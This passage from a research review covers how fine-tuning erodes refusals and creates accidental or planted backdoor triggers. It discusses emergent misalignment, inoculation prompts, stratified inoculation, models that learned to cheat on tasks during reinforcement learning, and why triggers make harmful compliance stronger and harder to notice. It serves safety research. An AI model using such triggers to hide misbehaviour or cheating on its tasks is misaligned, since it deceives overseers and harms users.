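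Results also vary by chance. Cao and colleagues found that training runs with the same model and dataset but different random seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for risky examples in Tulu 3, a dataset of 939,343 instructions and answers. They removed the 20% of examples that would move a model's weights in the direction closest to that of training on unsafe answers. Three small models trained on the remaining data were harder to jailbreak than models trained on the full dataset. For instance, the success rate of an automated attack on a Qwen3 model fell from 47.7% to 37%.

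In the removed data, they highlight failed attempts to run code, arithmetic story problems and simple coding tasks, rather than lists. They call these patterns suggestive because they did not test each one separately. Maths as a whole did not stand out either. The filter removed 19.4% of the examples in a subset based on GSM8K, close to the overall rate, and only 7.9% in another maths subset.

Neither Cao et al. nor Reddy et al. compared harmful requests that matched the training style with ones that did not. Their results therefore support the general finding about benign fine-tuning but are not replications of the matching effect.

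### Can refusals in the same style prevent the effect?

Safety training before benign fine-tuning may not be enough to preserve refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a Llama 3 model with extra safety training on 10,000 examples had an attack success rate of 0%, which rose to 59.6% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

Xiao and colleagues instead add refusals to the fine-tuning data. Their method, SafeStyle, takes 50 safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, rewrites them in the same style as the 10,000 harmless examples, and mixes them in. This trains the model to refuse harmful requests even in that style. Adding more safety examples reduced attack success further, but the model learned the style less well.

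The researchers compared SafeStyle with five other defences. One used ordinary refusals in a mix of styles, and another limited how far fine-tuning could change the first tokens of an answer. The table shows the change in the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B for harmful requests written in the training style.

| Training style | Ordinary refusals | Limits on first tokens | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
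| Lists | −0.032 | +0.005 | −0.036 |
| Poems | +0.166 | +0.006 | −0.015 |
| News stories | +0.045 | −0.010 | −0.082 |
| Legal documents | +0.096 | −0.065 | −0.086 |
| Archaic English | −0.069 | +0.002 | −0.340 |
| Code | −0.017 | +0.002 | −0.084 |

With SafeStyle, the model was at least as safe as before fine-tuning in every style. Matching the refusals to the style added little for lists, where ordinary refusals did almost as well. For poems, ordinary refusals still left a rise of 0.166, which SafeStyle removed.

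Limiting changes to the first tokens also prevented most of the harm on Llama, which fits the idea that fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing how answers begin. But the model learned the training style less well. After legal training, a measure of how often a judge preferred Qwen2.5-3B's answers to GPT-4o's rose by 11.5 points with these limits and by 29.7 points with SafeStyle. The limits also failed on Gemma-3-12B with archaic English, where attack success rose by 0.267.

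The other three defences were a safety instruction added only at test time, freezing the layers of the model most involved in safety, and paraphrasing the safety examples to resemble the training data. Across three models and eight training sets, SafeStyle ranked first for safety in nearly every comparison. It ranked fourth for learning the style among seven methods, including fine-tuning with no defence.

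Matching matters less when the training data contains many styles. Fine-tuning on Dolly without a defence raised the attack success rate by 0.295 to 0.416, depending on the model. Ordinary refusals prevented this rise on all three models, and SafeStyle lowered the rate by less than 0.01 more than they did. On Alpaca, SafeStyle's advantage over ordinary refusals ranged from 0.012 to 0.058. A developer with varied data could get most of the benefit from a small number of ordinary refusals.

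SafeStyle also protected Llama when attackers used styles other than the training style. After fine-tuning on news stories or legal documents with SafeStyle, the average attack success rate across six styles was about 0.015 lower than in the untuned model. Ordinary refusals lowered it by about 0.01, so most of this protection did not depend on matching the style. SafeStyle had little to prevent in a Llama model trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, because even fine-tuning without a defense raised attack success by only 0.063 for news stories and 0.013 for legal documents.

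The model may also refuse more harmless requests. For example, training on fifty refusals in list form might make it more likely to refuse harmless list requests about medicine or security. The models still did well on ordinary instructions, so they can't have refused many of those, but ordinary instructions are a poor test of whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The wording of the training refusals may also matter. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models answered more of these harmless requests when the training refusals used 15 different phrasings instead of one stock sentence. They answered still more when the training examples explained the problem without a refusal sentence.

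Xiao and colleagues do not report testing for this drawback. One of their seven benchmarks, XSTest, pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that look similar, but they used only the unsafe requests.

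## Can ordinary training create harmful triggers by accident?

Fine-tuning can create an unintended harmful trigger, at least in experiments that simulate such accidents. If the faulty examples in a training set share a harmless feature, such as a topic or a format, the model may learn to misbehave only when that feature is present.

In these experiments, training a model on one narrow fault makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. The standard example is a model fine-tuned to write code with security flaws without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a model may praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, although its fine-tuning data contained only code. A harmless fault can also have this effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*,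 produced some emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 by training it to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Emergent misalignment is different from compliance with harmful requests, which StrongREJECT measures. The usual test for emergent misalignment asks eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and none requests anything harmful. A model could do badly on this test and still refuse to help with a crime, or do well and still comply with every harmful request. GPT-4o rates how well each answer fits human values, from 0 to 100. Dubiński and colleagues discard incoherent answers and count any other answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Tan and colleagues use a cut-off of 50, so the rates in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

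### What happens when harmless data surrounds the faulty data?

When developers train on faulty data, it is usually a few bad examples in a large, mostly harmless dataset. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. In one version, 20% of the recipes were for fish or seafood and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the other 80% were safe recipes for other dishes. The researchers then asked the models the eight test questions, both in their usual form and reworded to mention fish or the sea.

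GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. On three of the sea-themed questions, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time (making money quickly), 1.4% (choosing dinner guests) and 8.7% (being bored on a fishing trip). The researchers call this conditional misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

These rates are low and come from only 100 answers per question. If they describe a single trained model, 1.4% is one answer. The difference between sea-themed and ordinary questions was also less clear in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but an appendix shows some from GPT-4.1 even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous. The pattern is still fairly convincing because both models gave more misaligned answers on average to sea-themed questions at every proportion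 of poisonous recipes.

The effect was much larger with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions and trained three models on each mixture. The cue was a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message) telling the model to answer in a code-like format. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with this instruction, and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time. Without the instruction, GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1 below 2.1%, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

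Earlier work had found that GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time without any cue. Adding a small amount of ordinary conversation to the training data therefore seems to remove most of the misbehaviour that a routine test would find, but much less of the misbehaviour that follows the cue. Cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the format instruction only slightly, from 25.0% to 22.3%.

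Other code templates also raised the rate, as did a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, though the note had a smaller effect on GPT-4o. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner, a style instruction that an ordinary user could easily include.

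Further training on harmless data removed nearly all of the harm but probably did not fully remove the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the ordinary test. With the format instruction, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%, or at most about ten of the 2,400 answers collected from three models. The untuned model gave no misaligned answers, so some effect of the insecure code probably remained.

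Dubiński and colleagues also describe a larger effect, found at Anthropic in a more realistic setting. Researchers there studied models that had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning and had become broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts stopped the misbehaviour in chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. Nobody had planted a trigger, but the safety training had covered only chat-like situations.

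### How does an inoculation prompt work?

An inoculation prompt is an instruction added during training that asks for an unwanted trait, so that the model shows the trait less when the instruction is absent. Developers might use one when their data teaches something useful along with something they don't want. They write the instruction as a short system prompt, attach it to the training examples that show the trait, and fine-tune the model as usual without changing the answers. They remove the prompt after training.

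Tan and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When the training examples included a system prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. The researchers then trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious. When tested without that prompt, the models showed very little emergent misalignment, although they still wrote insecure code.

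The researchers' tentative explanation is that the prompt makes the unwanted answers less surprising. Suppose the first Spanish word of an answer has a probability of 1%. Its training loss, −log p, is 4.6. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.7, and training changes the model's answers less when the instruction is absent.

This would explain why the prompt's meaning matters. For insecure code, the general prompt about malice worked, and so did a specific one saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors. A meaningless string did not work, and neither did a near-copy of the specific prompt that discussed writing code but left out the errors.

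In a further test, Tan and colleagues first gave a neutral prompt a meaning. They taught a small Qwen model to answer in German when its system prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt named it Bob. They then trained it on German answers under the name Alice, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made the model answer in German as Bob too. The name Alice worked as an inoculation prompt only after the model had learned to associate it with German. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker result.

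The failure of the meaningless string shows that a model can misbehave without a cue even when every faulty training example contained it. In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, a meaningless string did limit the misbehaviour to prompts that contained it, but that training set also included 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. The recipe experiment had a similar contrast between poisonous fish dishes and safe dishes of other kinds. An irrelevant feature may become an accidental trigger only if the data also contains good examples without it, and large mixed datasets usually contain such examples.

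Inoculation can also weaken a trigger someone else has planted. Tan and colleagues added a system prompt to the training data containing the meaningless string. In it, they wrote that the assistant was malicious only when an unusual token appeared. This greatly reduced the string's effect, even though they did not identify the string in the prompt. Prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

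Reducing broad misbehaviour did not make the models better at refusing harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, models trained on insecure code with the inoculation prompt gave slightly more harmful answers than models trained without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tan and colleagues had expected the models to refuse somewhat less often, because the training teaches them to follow a harmful instruction.

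### How can an inoculation prompt become a trigger?

Removing the inoculation prompt after training hides the unwanted trait, but the model may still show it when given a similar prompt. Tan and colleagues noticed that a short system prompt about the security of the model's code could bring back broad misbehaviour, even without an instruction to misbehave.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a benign system prompt could trigger misaligned answers. They trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code, using the inoculation prompt about malice. The models then gave misaligned answers when system prompts asked for honesty or truth-seeking, and gave especially many when one encouraged politically incorrect bluntness. The same prompts did not have this effect on untuned GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

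Another experiment shows how unpredictable these triggers can be. The training set contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions that asked for answers in an unusual format. The answers to those 90 questions matched details of Hitler's life, such as a favourite composer. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. One kept the persona anyway, and they left it out of the analysis. The others rarely gave their name as Hitler without the prompt, but almost always did with it.

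Other prompts brought the persona back, including an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character. A prompt about being funny in role-play had no effect on some models but produced the name up to 90% of the time in others, although all had trained on the same data. When the inoculation prompt was more specific, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century, only that prompt and close paraphrases brought the persona back.

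These experiments mostly trained models on answers written by another model or a person. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, which seems to make the inoculation prompt less harmful in some cases. After GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In a matching test on Qwen3-32B, the source of the answers made almost no difference (12.1% and 12.0%).

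Including written-out reasoning in the training answers had similarly mixed results. Compared with training on the same answers without reasoning, it lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 6.3% to 3.1% but did not help Qwen3-32B. Anthropic's production training combines reasoning with the model's own answers, and its researchers report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in this training by 75% to 90%. Those tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they could not show whether it had become a trigger.

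### Can developers make the trigger narrower?

Standard inoculation attaches the same prompt to every training example, so the model never sees good behaviour without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) presents stratified inoculation, which also trains the model on a small set of clean examples without the prompt. These show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. In the main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training set.

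The clean examples have varied system prompts. Some are neutral, some state an unrelated fact, and others contain instructions to show the opposite of the unwanted trait or to reject the inoculation prompt. All the other examples have the inoculation prompt. Training therefore teaches the model to behave well in many contexts and badly in one.

Three of the experiments trained models on dangerous advice. The unsafe-advice scores below range from 0 to 100 and are averages over six kinds of system prompt with no request for unsafe advice. The misalignment rates come from 48 general questions under a neutral system prompt.

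| Training data | Unsafe advice, standard inoculation | Unsafe advice, stratified | Misalignment, standard inoculation | Misalignment, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 28.5% | 12.6% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 11.0% | 2.1% |
| Medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 29.3% | 10.6% |

Stratified inoculation reduced both measures in all three cases. Some of the remaining misalignment may not come from the harmful examples, because a model trained only on safe financial advice still had a misalignment rate of 17.4%. But in the financial experiment, stratified inoculation also made the model use less of the technical language it was supposed to learn.

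Judging by the unsafe-advice scores, the trigger became narrower, since fewer unrelated prompts brought out the trained fault. It is less clear whether fewer prompts also brought out broad misbehaviour, which the researchers measured mainly under a neutral prompt. They tried to repeat one of the benign-prompt experiments by Dubiński and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, but misaligned answers were too rare for a useful comparison: 5 out of 742 with standard inoculation and 6 out of 731 with the stratified method.

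The inoculation prompt still works as a trigger after this training. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened it by replacing some of the harmful answers paired with that prompt with safe ones. Replacing half of them roughly halved the unwanted behaviour when the prompt was present.

### Is the misbehaviour worse than it would be without the cue?

All of these experiments support the claim that misbehaviour can be confined to a context. A separate claim is that misbehaviour in that context is more common than it would have been after the same training without the cue. Let E(a,b) be the rate of misaligned answers, where a and b indicate whether the cue is present in training and in testing, as in H(a,b). The first claim requires E(1,1) to be well above E(1,0), and the second requires E(1,1) to be above E(0,0).

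The recipe and code-mixing experiments can't test the stronger claim because they have no E(0,0). For the recipes, E(0,0) would come from a model trained on the same number of poisonous recipes, spread evenly over fish and other dishes. That model might have given more or fewer misaligned answers than the one trained with the fish cue.

Dubiński and colleagues measured all four rates in experiments with an educational cue. They trained some models on insecure code or bad security advice that the user had requested for teaching purposes, and others on the same faulty answers to ordinary requests. The results below are from experiments in which another model wrote the training answers.

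| Model and training data | E(0,0) | E(0,1) | E(1,0) | E(1,1) | E(1,1) − E(0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 57.7% | 64.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% | −49.7 points |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code, second version | 35.8% | 43.9% | 0.6% | 7.3% | −28.5 points |
| GPT-4.1, security advice | 56.3% | 67.8% | 0% | 11.6% | −44.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B, security advice | 51.4% | 57.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% | −48.1 points |

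In every case, the misbehaviour appeared only in the educational context, and even there it was far weaker than after training without the cue. The test wording only resembled the training requests, so an exact match might have given higher rates, though probably not 30 to 50 points higher. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers with the educational cue, the misbehaviour almost disappeared even with the cue present.

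An educational purpose, unlike a random phrase, gives an innocent reason for writing bad code. We can therefore infer little from these results about irrelevant triggers.

In the Hitler experiment, training with the inoculation prompt clearly strengthened one behaviour, which was the model naming itself Hitler. The inoculated models did this almost every time with the prompt, compared with 31% for models trained and tested without it. The prompt was not enough by itself, since it lowered the rate to zero in models that had not trained with it. On the eight general questions, however, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time with the prompt, compared with 11% for models trained and tested without it. Other system prompts moved the 11% figure anywhere between 3% and 19%, so a difference of two points is weak evidence of an increase in broad misbehaviour.

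The best evidence about arbitrary cues comes from an extension of stratified inoculation. Dymkiewicz and colleagues added a password, a word fragment unrelated to the advice, to the inoculation prompt on the harmful examples. They worded the prompt to specify that the unwanted behaviour applied only when the password was present. Some safe examples carried the same prompt with a wrong password. They also trained a control model on the same examples with all the password wording removed.

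| Training data | Trained and tested with the password | Control without passwords | Ordinary fine-tuning, neutral test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 76.8% | 66.6% | 76.0% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 49.6% | 25.9% | 33.9% |
| Medical advice | 71.0% | 58.6% | 59.9% |

In all three cases, the password raised the rate of misaligned answers 10 to 24 points above the control's, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. But the control model, which had no passwords, was trained on both harmful and safe answers under the same inoculation prompt, with nothing to indicate which to give. As in the 2023 backdoor experiment by Qi and colleagues, the password may only have kept the safe examples from weakening the effect of the harmful ones.

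Ordinary fine-tuning mostly avoids that conflict, since only 5% of its examples were safe and none carried an inoculation prompt. The password model's rate was about the same as the ordinary models' for financial advice and 11 to 16 points higher for the other two. Those increases are hard to attribute to the password alone, because the prompt that contained it also asked for dangerous advice, while the ordinary models were given a neutral prompt.

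## Why might an irrelevant trigger make a model more harmful?

Murphy and colleagues write that they "do not have a complete answer" to why a jailbreak prompt, or even a phrase unrelated to safety, makes fine-tuning so much more harmful. The evidence suggests four possible causes. The trigger may give the model an easier rule to learn, move requests outside the range covered by refusal training, or draw on features the model already has. Alternatively, the trigger itself may do little, and the altered opening of the target answers may cause the extra harm. These explanations can be true together, and different phrases may work in different ways.

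### Does the trigger give the model an easier rule to learn?

Fine-tuning on harmful examples without a trigger has to change how the model responds to ordinary harmful requests, which safety training has taught it to refuse. If every harmful example contains a trigger, the model can also reduce the loss by learning to comply when the trigger is present.

A toy model shows how this could raise compliance. It is only an illustration and leaves out most of what happens in a language model. Let the probability of complying with a harmful request be 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with

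z = −4 + u + vT.

T is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. The weight u stands for a general tendency to comply, and v for the extra tendency when the trigger is present. Both start at zero, so the untuned model complies about 2% of the time, with or without the trigger.

Every training example has a compliant answer, so the loss is log(1 + e^(−z)). Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with extremely small steps, u grows at a rate of 1/(1 + e^z). If the examples carry the trigger, v grows at the same rate. If they don't, v stays at zero. So

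dz/dt = k/(1 + e^z),

where k is 1 for raw training and 2 for training with the trigger. Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^z shows that z + e^z grows at the constant rate k, and therefore

z + e^z = −4 + e^(−4) + kt.

At time 4, the right-hand side is 0.018 for raw training, which gives z = −0.56 and a compliance rate of 0.36. With the trigger, the right-hand side is 4.018, which gives z = 1.08 and a compliance rate of 0.75. u and v contributed equally to the rise in z, so removing the trigger lowers z to −1.46 and the compliance rate to 0.19.

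| Time | Raw training | Triggered training, trigger present | Triggered training, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

The trigger makes the model more compliant and also hides part of the change, even though no training example contains a refusal. The gain in compliance is large in the middle of training and small at the start and end. The toy model's figures at time 4 happen to resemble GPT-4o's scores with and without a style directive, but the toy model was not fitted to those results.

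In this model, the trigger acts like a higher learning rate. Raw training at twice the learning rate also reaches 0.75 at time 4, though the trained model then complies just as often without a trigger. Tuning the training settings could therefore erase the trigger's advantage in severity, which may be why Hossain and colleagues found no average gain from the date trigger when each attack used its best settings.

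The toy model may also explain why different models' scores are closer together after jailbreak-tuning than after raw harmful fine-tuning, a question Murphy and colleagues leave open. Suppose a second model has stronger refusals and starts at z = −6. At time 4, raw training brings the first model to 0.36 and the second to 0.11, while training with the trigger brings them to 0.75 and 0.61. Faster learning moves both models closer to the maximum, where their starting points matter less. Anything else that made training more potent would have the same effect, so the clustering is not specific evidence for an easier rule.

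A longer trigger might supply several cues instead of one. With three cues, each with its own weight, z + e^z grows at a rate of 4. At time 4, compliance is 0.91 with the trigger and 0.08 without it, so the longer trigger produces more harm when present and less when absent, which makes the backdoor harder to notice. Results in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* fit this idea. Researchers tested candidate triggers on Qwen3-8B, poisoning a separate model for each. Long, structured phrases produced the planted behaviour 94–95% of the time when present and 0–18% when absent. Short medical phrases were much less selective, even though they were rare in ordinary text, and the researchers leave the reason for future work.

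The other finding comes from Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after three Latin words. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% in four of the five other orders, and 69.8% when fully reversed. They suggest that the model detects each word separately and then adds the signals together.

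The toy model has no benign examples, which might keep u small without affecting v, and so increase the trigger's advantage at low poisoning rates. It also treats all harmful requests as identical and ignores the quality of the answers. Finally, it gives the trigger its own weight and assumes that the trigger is as easy to learn from as the request. A real model uses the same weights for both, and an unfamiliar string may be harder to learn from.

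Direct evidence that triggers speed up learning comes mostly from image classifiers. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine backdoor attacks, each of which poisoned 10% of a standard image dataset. The loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. The more effective the attack, the faster the loss fell. But a classifier can label a poisoned image from the trigger alone, while it needs many visual features to label a clean one. A test of severity would instead compare the poisoned images with the same wrongly labelled images without the trigger.

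A classifier's training settings also affect how readily it learns a backdoor. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) describes a range of settings in which models were accurate on clean data and still resisted the backdoor. If the same is true of language models, a trigger could speed up learning at some settings and have little effect at others.

The main evidence against this explanation is that the date trigger had no consistent advantage on Llama and Qwen, even at the intermediate settings where the toy model gives the largest gain. If a trigger provides an easier rule, these models either did not learn it quickly or learned the raw examples just as fast.

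### Does the trigger take requests outside refusal training?

Refusal training covers only a limited variety of requests. A harmful request followed by an unrelated paragraph is unlike most of them, so the model's refusal may be weaker and easier for fine-tuning to remove. Murphy and colleagues raise this possibility for their paragraph trigger, which they say might confuse the model.

If this were the main cause, a trigger should raise harmfulness even in a model that never trained with it, once raw harmful fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. H(0,1) would then be higher than H(0,0). They are equal in the toy model because v stays at zero. The research-framing jailbreak prompt had this effect on GPT-4, but it explicitly asks for uncensored answers, so the result is weak evidence about random words.

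Another of their experiments compared two ways of training models to answer harmful requests in languages with little training data. One kept the request in English and added an instruction to answer in the other language, while the other translated the whole request. The results varied, but on average the English version with the added instruction produced more harmful models. Murphy and colleagues suggest that safety training may cover that instruction less well than requests written entirely in the other language. But the instruction is also a fixed phrase that appears in every harmful example, so it could equally be acting as an easy cue.

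The correlation between a prompt's strength before and after fine-tuning also fits this explanation, because if a phrase already weakens refusals, fine-tuning would not need to weaken them as much. But the correlation is based on few data points, and the ciphers may account for part of it. Answers in cipher tend to be poor both before and after fine-tuning, which would give those prompts low StrongREJECT scores both times.

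The correlation also says little about triggers that have no effect on an untuned model. Suppose a straight line relates a phrase's score on the untuned model, x, to its score after jailbreak-tuning, y:

y = a + bx.

The correlation concerns the slope, *b*. A random phrase has an *x* close to zero, so its expected score is roughly the intercept, *a*, and its severity gain is roughly *a* minus the score for raw harmful fine-tuning. Even a perfect correlation would not explain why *a* should be higher than the raw score.

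Added text can weaken refusal signals inside a model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to represent refusal along several directions in its internal state. Jailbreak prompts reduced the signal along the first five directions by 10% to 58%. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a learned trigger lowered the refusal signal of a 7-billion-parameter model in 95 of 100 pairs of conversations with identical harmful requests. All four explanations fit such a drop, because a model that has begun to comply should have a weaker refusal signal whatever the cause. To support this explanation over the other three, researchers would have to find the drop before the model was trained with the trigger.

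### Does the trigger borrow features the model already has?

Language models already distinguish formal requests from casual ones, and simple explanations from technical ones. If every harmful example asks for a formal answer, fine-tuning may only need to connect the model's existing feature for formality to compliance. If the trigger is a set of random words, the model would first have to learn to recognise the combination.

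This explanation suits style directives better than random words. The clearest evidence for it is behavioural: after training on harmless lists, models became more likely to answer harmful requests for lists, even when the wording was new, and an inoculation prompt worked only if the model understood what it meant. The GPT-4 results also fit this explanation, since the neutral-context directive increased harmfulness more than the sentence stating the year did. But the directive is several times as long as that sentence, and a longer phrase may be a stronger cue regardless of its meaning.

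Studies of harmless triggers have found that the triggers reuse some of the model's existing components. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models (1, 8 and 24 billion parameters) that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another to see how the output changes, to rank the attention heads by how much each contributed to the switch. Attention heads are the components that carry information between tokens. They ranked the heads for ordinary French or German text in the same way and compared the top ten from each ranking.

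The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, was between 0.18 and 0.43. For two lists of ten, that means three to six shared heads. Chance would give an overlap below 0.01. The researchers conclude that the triggers use the model's existing mechanism for choosing a language, but they leave open whether harmful triggers work the same way.

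In the 8-billion-parameter model, Kulumba and colleagues used ordinary sentences to train probes to tell French from English. In many of the middle and later layers, the probes classified the triggered state as English, even though disrupting that state stopped the switch to French. The final layer turned the signal into French words and accounted for about 63% of the effect. This suggests that the trigger's signal stays separate from the ordinary signal for French through much of the model and joins it near the end. The researchers caution that the difference between French and English is poorly defined in many of those layers, so the probes may be missing a signal that is not actually separate.

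A trigger's effect may also depend on the behaviour it calls up. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports attempts to produce a language switch without the trigger by amplifying internal features linked to it. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this produced French up to 26% of the time but German, which the model had seen much less of in training, at most 1% of the time. If harmful compliance works similarly, a trigger should have more effect on a model that refuses but still has a strong underlying tendency to comply. That might help explain why the gains were clearer on large commercial models, though nobody has tested this.

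Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on harmful triggers in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They gave Qwen3-8B several backdoors, including one that made it answer harmful requests after a statement of the year. They then looked for what had changed using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal state into a large set of features. Five features were among the ten most altered in at least two of three backdoors. For the harmful-request backdoor, suppressing one of these five lowered attack success by 98 percentage points. Amplifying the same feature without the trigger produced the harmful behaviour 58% of the time.

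The same features affected some backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them, but unevenly. Suppressing one feature removed a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. For a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, suppressing any of the five features lowered its success by no more than 42 points. The autoencoder learned its features before this experiment and represents any new signal as a mixture of them, so finding them in a backdoored model doesn't prove that the trigger works through them. The suppression tests are better evidence because they changed what the model did.

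A backdoor unrelated to harmful requests can also overlap with refusal. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, trained Gemma-3-4B to insult the user after a trigger. They estimated the direction in the model's internal state that separated triggered from ordinary answers, and edited the weights to remove it. The insults almost stopped, but the model's rate of harmful responses to harmful requests rose by 14.0 percentage points. The rise was 11.6 points when they protected the main refusal direction during the edit, and 5.8 points with their full method, which protects four refusal directions.

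So a trigger with no connection to safety can involve some of the same internal directions as refusal. This does not show that the trigger weakens refusals, because harm increased when the researchers removed the backdoor direction, not when they used the trigger. An insult given in place of an answer is also a little like a refusal, which could explain some of the overlap.

### Does the opening of the answer do the work?

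If the cooperative openings in some of the target answers caused the extra harm, the trigger in the request would be almost incidental.

The probability of a compliant answer can be written as

P(comply) = P(cooperative opening) × P(compliant continuation | cooperative opening),

if compliant answers always begin cooperatively. Suppose that a safety-trained model begins cooperatively only 2% of the time, but continues with a compliant answer 90% of the time when it does. Its compliance rate is 1.8%. Raising the first probability to 80% raises compliance to 72%, without any change in what the model does later in the answer.

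*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why safety training might leave models in this condition. Even a base model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training has little loss left to reduce on the later tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues found support for the same idea when they limited how much fine-tuning could change the first tokens, which made refusals more durable under fine-tuning attacks.

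Very small changes to the opening of a response can have large effects. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers started an Olmo base model's answers with a single word of agreement. They tried two versions of the word that differed only in punctuation and spacing. The model gave harmful responses to 42.4% of unsafe requests with one version and to 0.2% with the other. Both versions moved the model's internal state towards the one it has during written-out reasoning. Similar internal changes can therefore accompany very different behaviour, which is a reason for caution about all the internal evidence above.

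The opening and the trigger may also work together. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that a model can learn to begin with a word of agreement when a trigger is present, and that this habit carries over to harmful requests even if all the fine-tuning data is benign. The trigger would then determine when the opening appears, and the opening would make compliance more likely.

Measurements by Cao and colleagues show that when benign fine-tuning weakens refusals, the change appears at the point just before the answer begins. In models with weakened refusals, the separation between harmful and harmless requests at that point was typically 38% of its original size, compared with 87% where refusals had survived. After 25 of the 200 training steps, the separation had already fallen to about half, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. These models had no triggers,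 and their training data did not share one opening, so the result does not show whether a repeated opening weakens refusals faster.

*GradShield* (2026), a paper about filtering harmful training data, began every harmful training answer with the same offer of help. Without the filter, training raised the attack success rate from 4% to 100%. Because 100% is the maximum, this result can't show whether adding the opening raised the rate more than training on the unmodified answers would have.

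The year sentence produced a 0.19 gain on GPT-4 even though the target answers apparently stayed the same. This is the best evidence that an altered opening is not the whole explanation, but the opening may account for part of the larger gains elsewhere.

### Which experiment would separate the explanations?

Comparing the four training sets proposed earlier, with and without the trigger and the cooperative opening, would show how much the opening contributes. Distinguishing the other explanations requires a few more comparisons. Every training set in the table below has the same harmful requests and benign examples, in the same numbers. The target answers are also identical, except in the last row. The table lists the result researchers would expect, compared with raw harmful fine-tuning, if each explanation were the only cause.

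| Change from raw harmful fine-tuning | Easier rule | Outside refusal training | Existing features | Answer opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same random words in training and testing | Gain | Gain | Little or no gain | No gain |
| Different random words in every training and test request | Little or no gain | Gain | Little or no gain | No gain |
| Meaningful phrase of the same length in training and testing | Gain | Little or no gain | Largest gain | No gain |
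| Random words in testing only | No gain | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Cooperative opening in training answers only | No gain | No gain | No gain | Gain |

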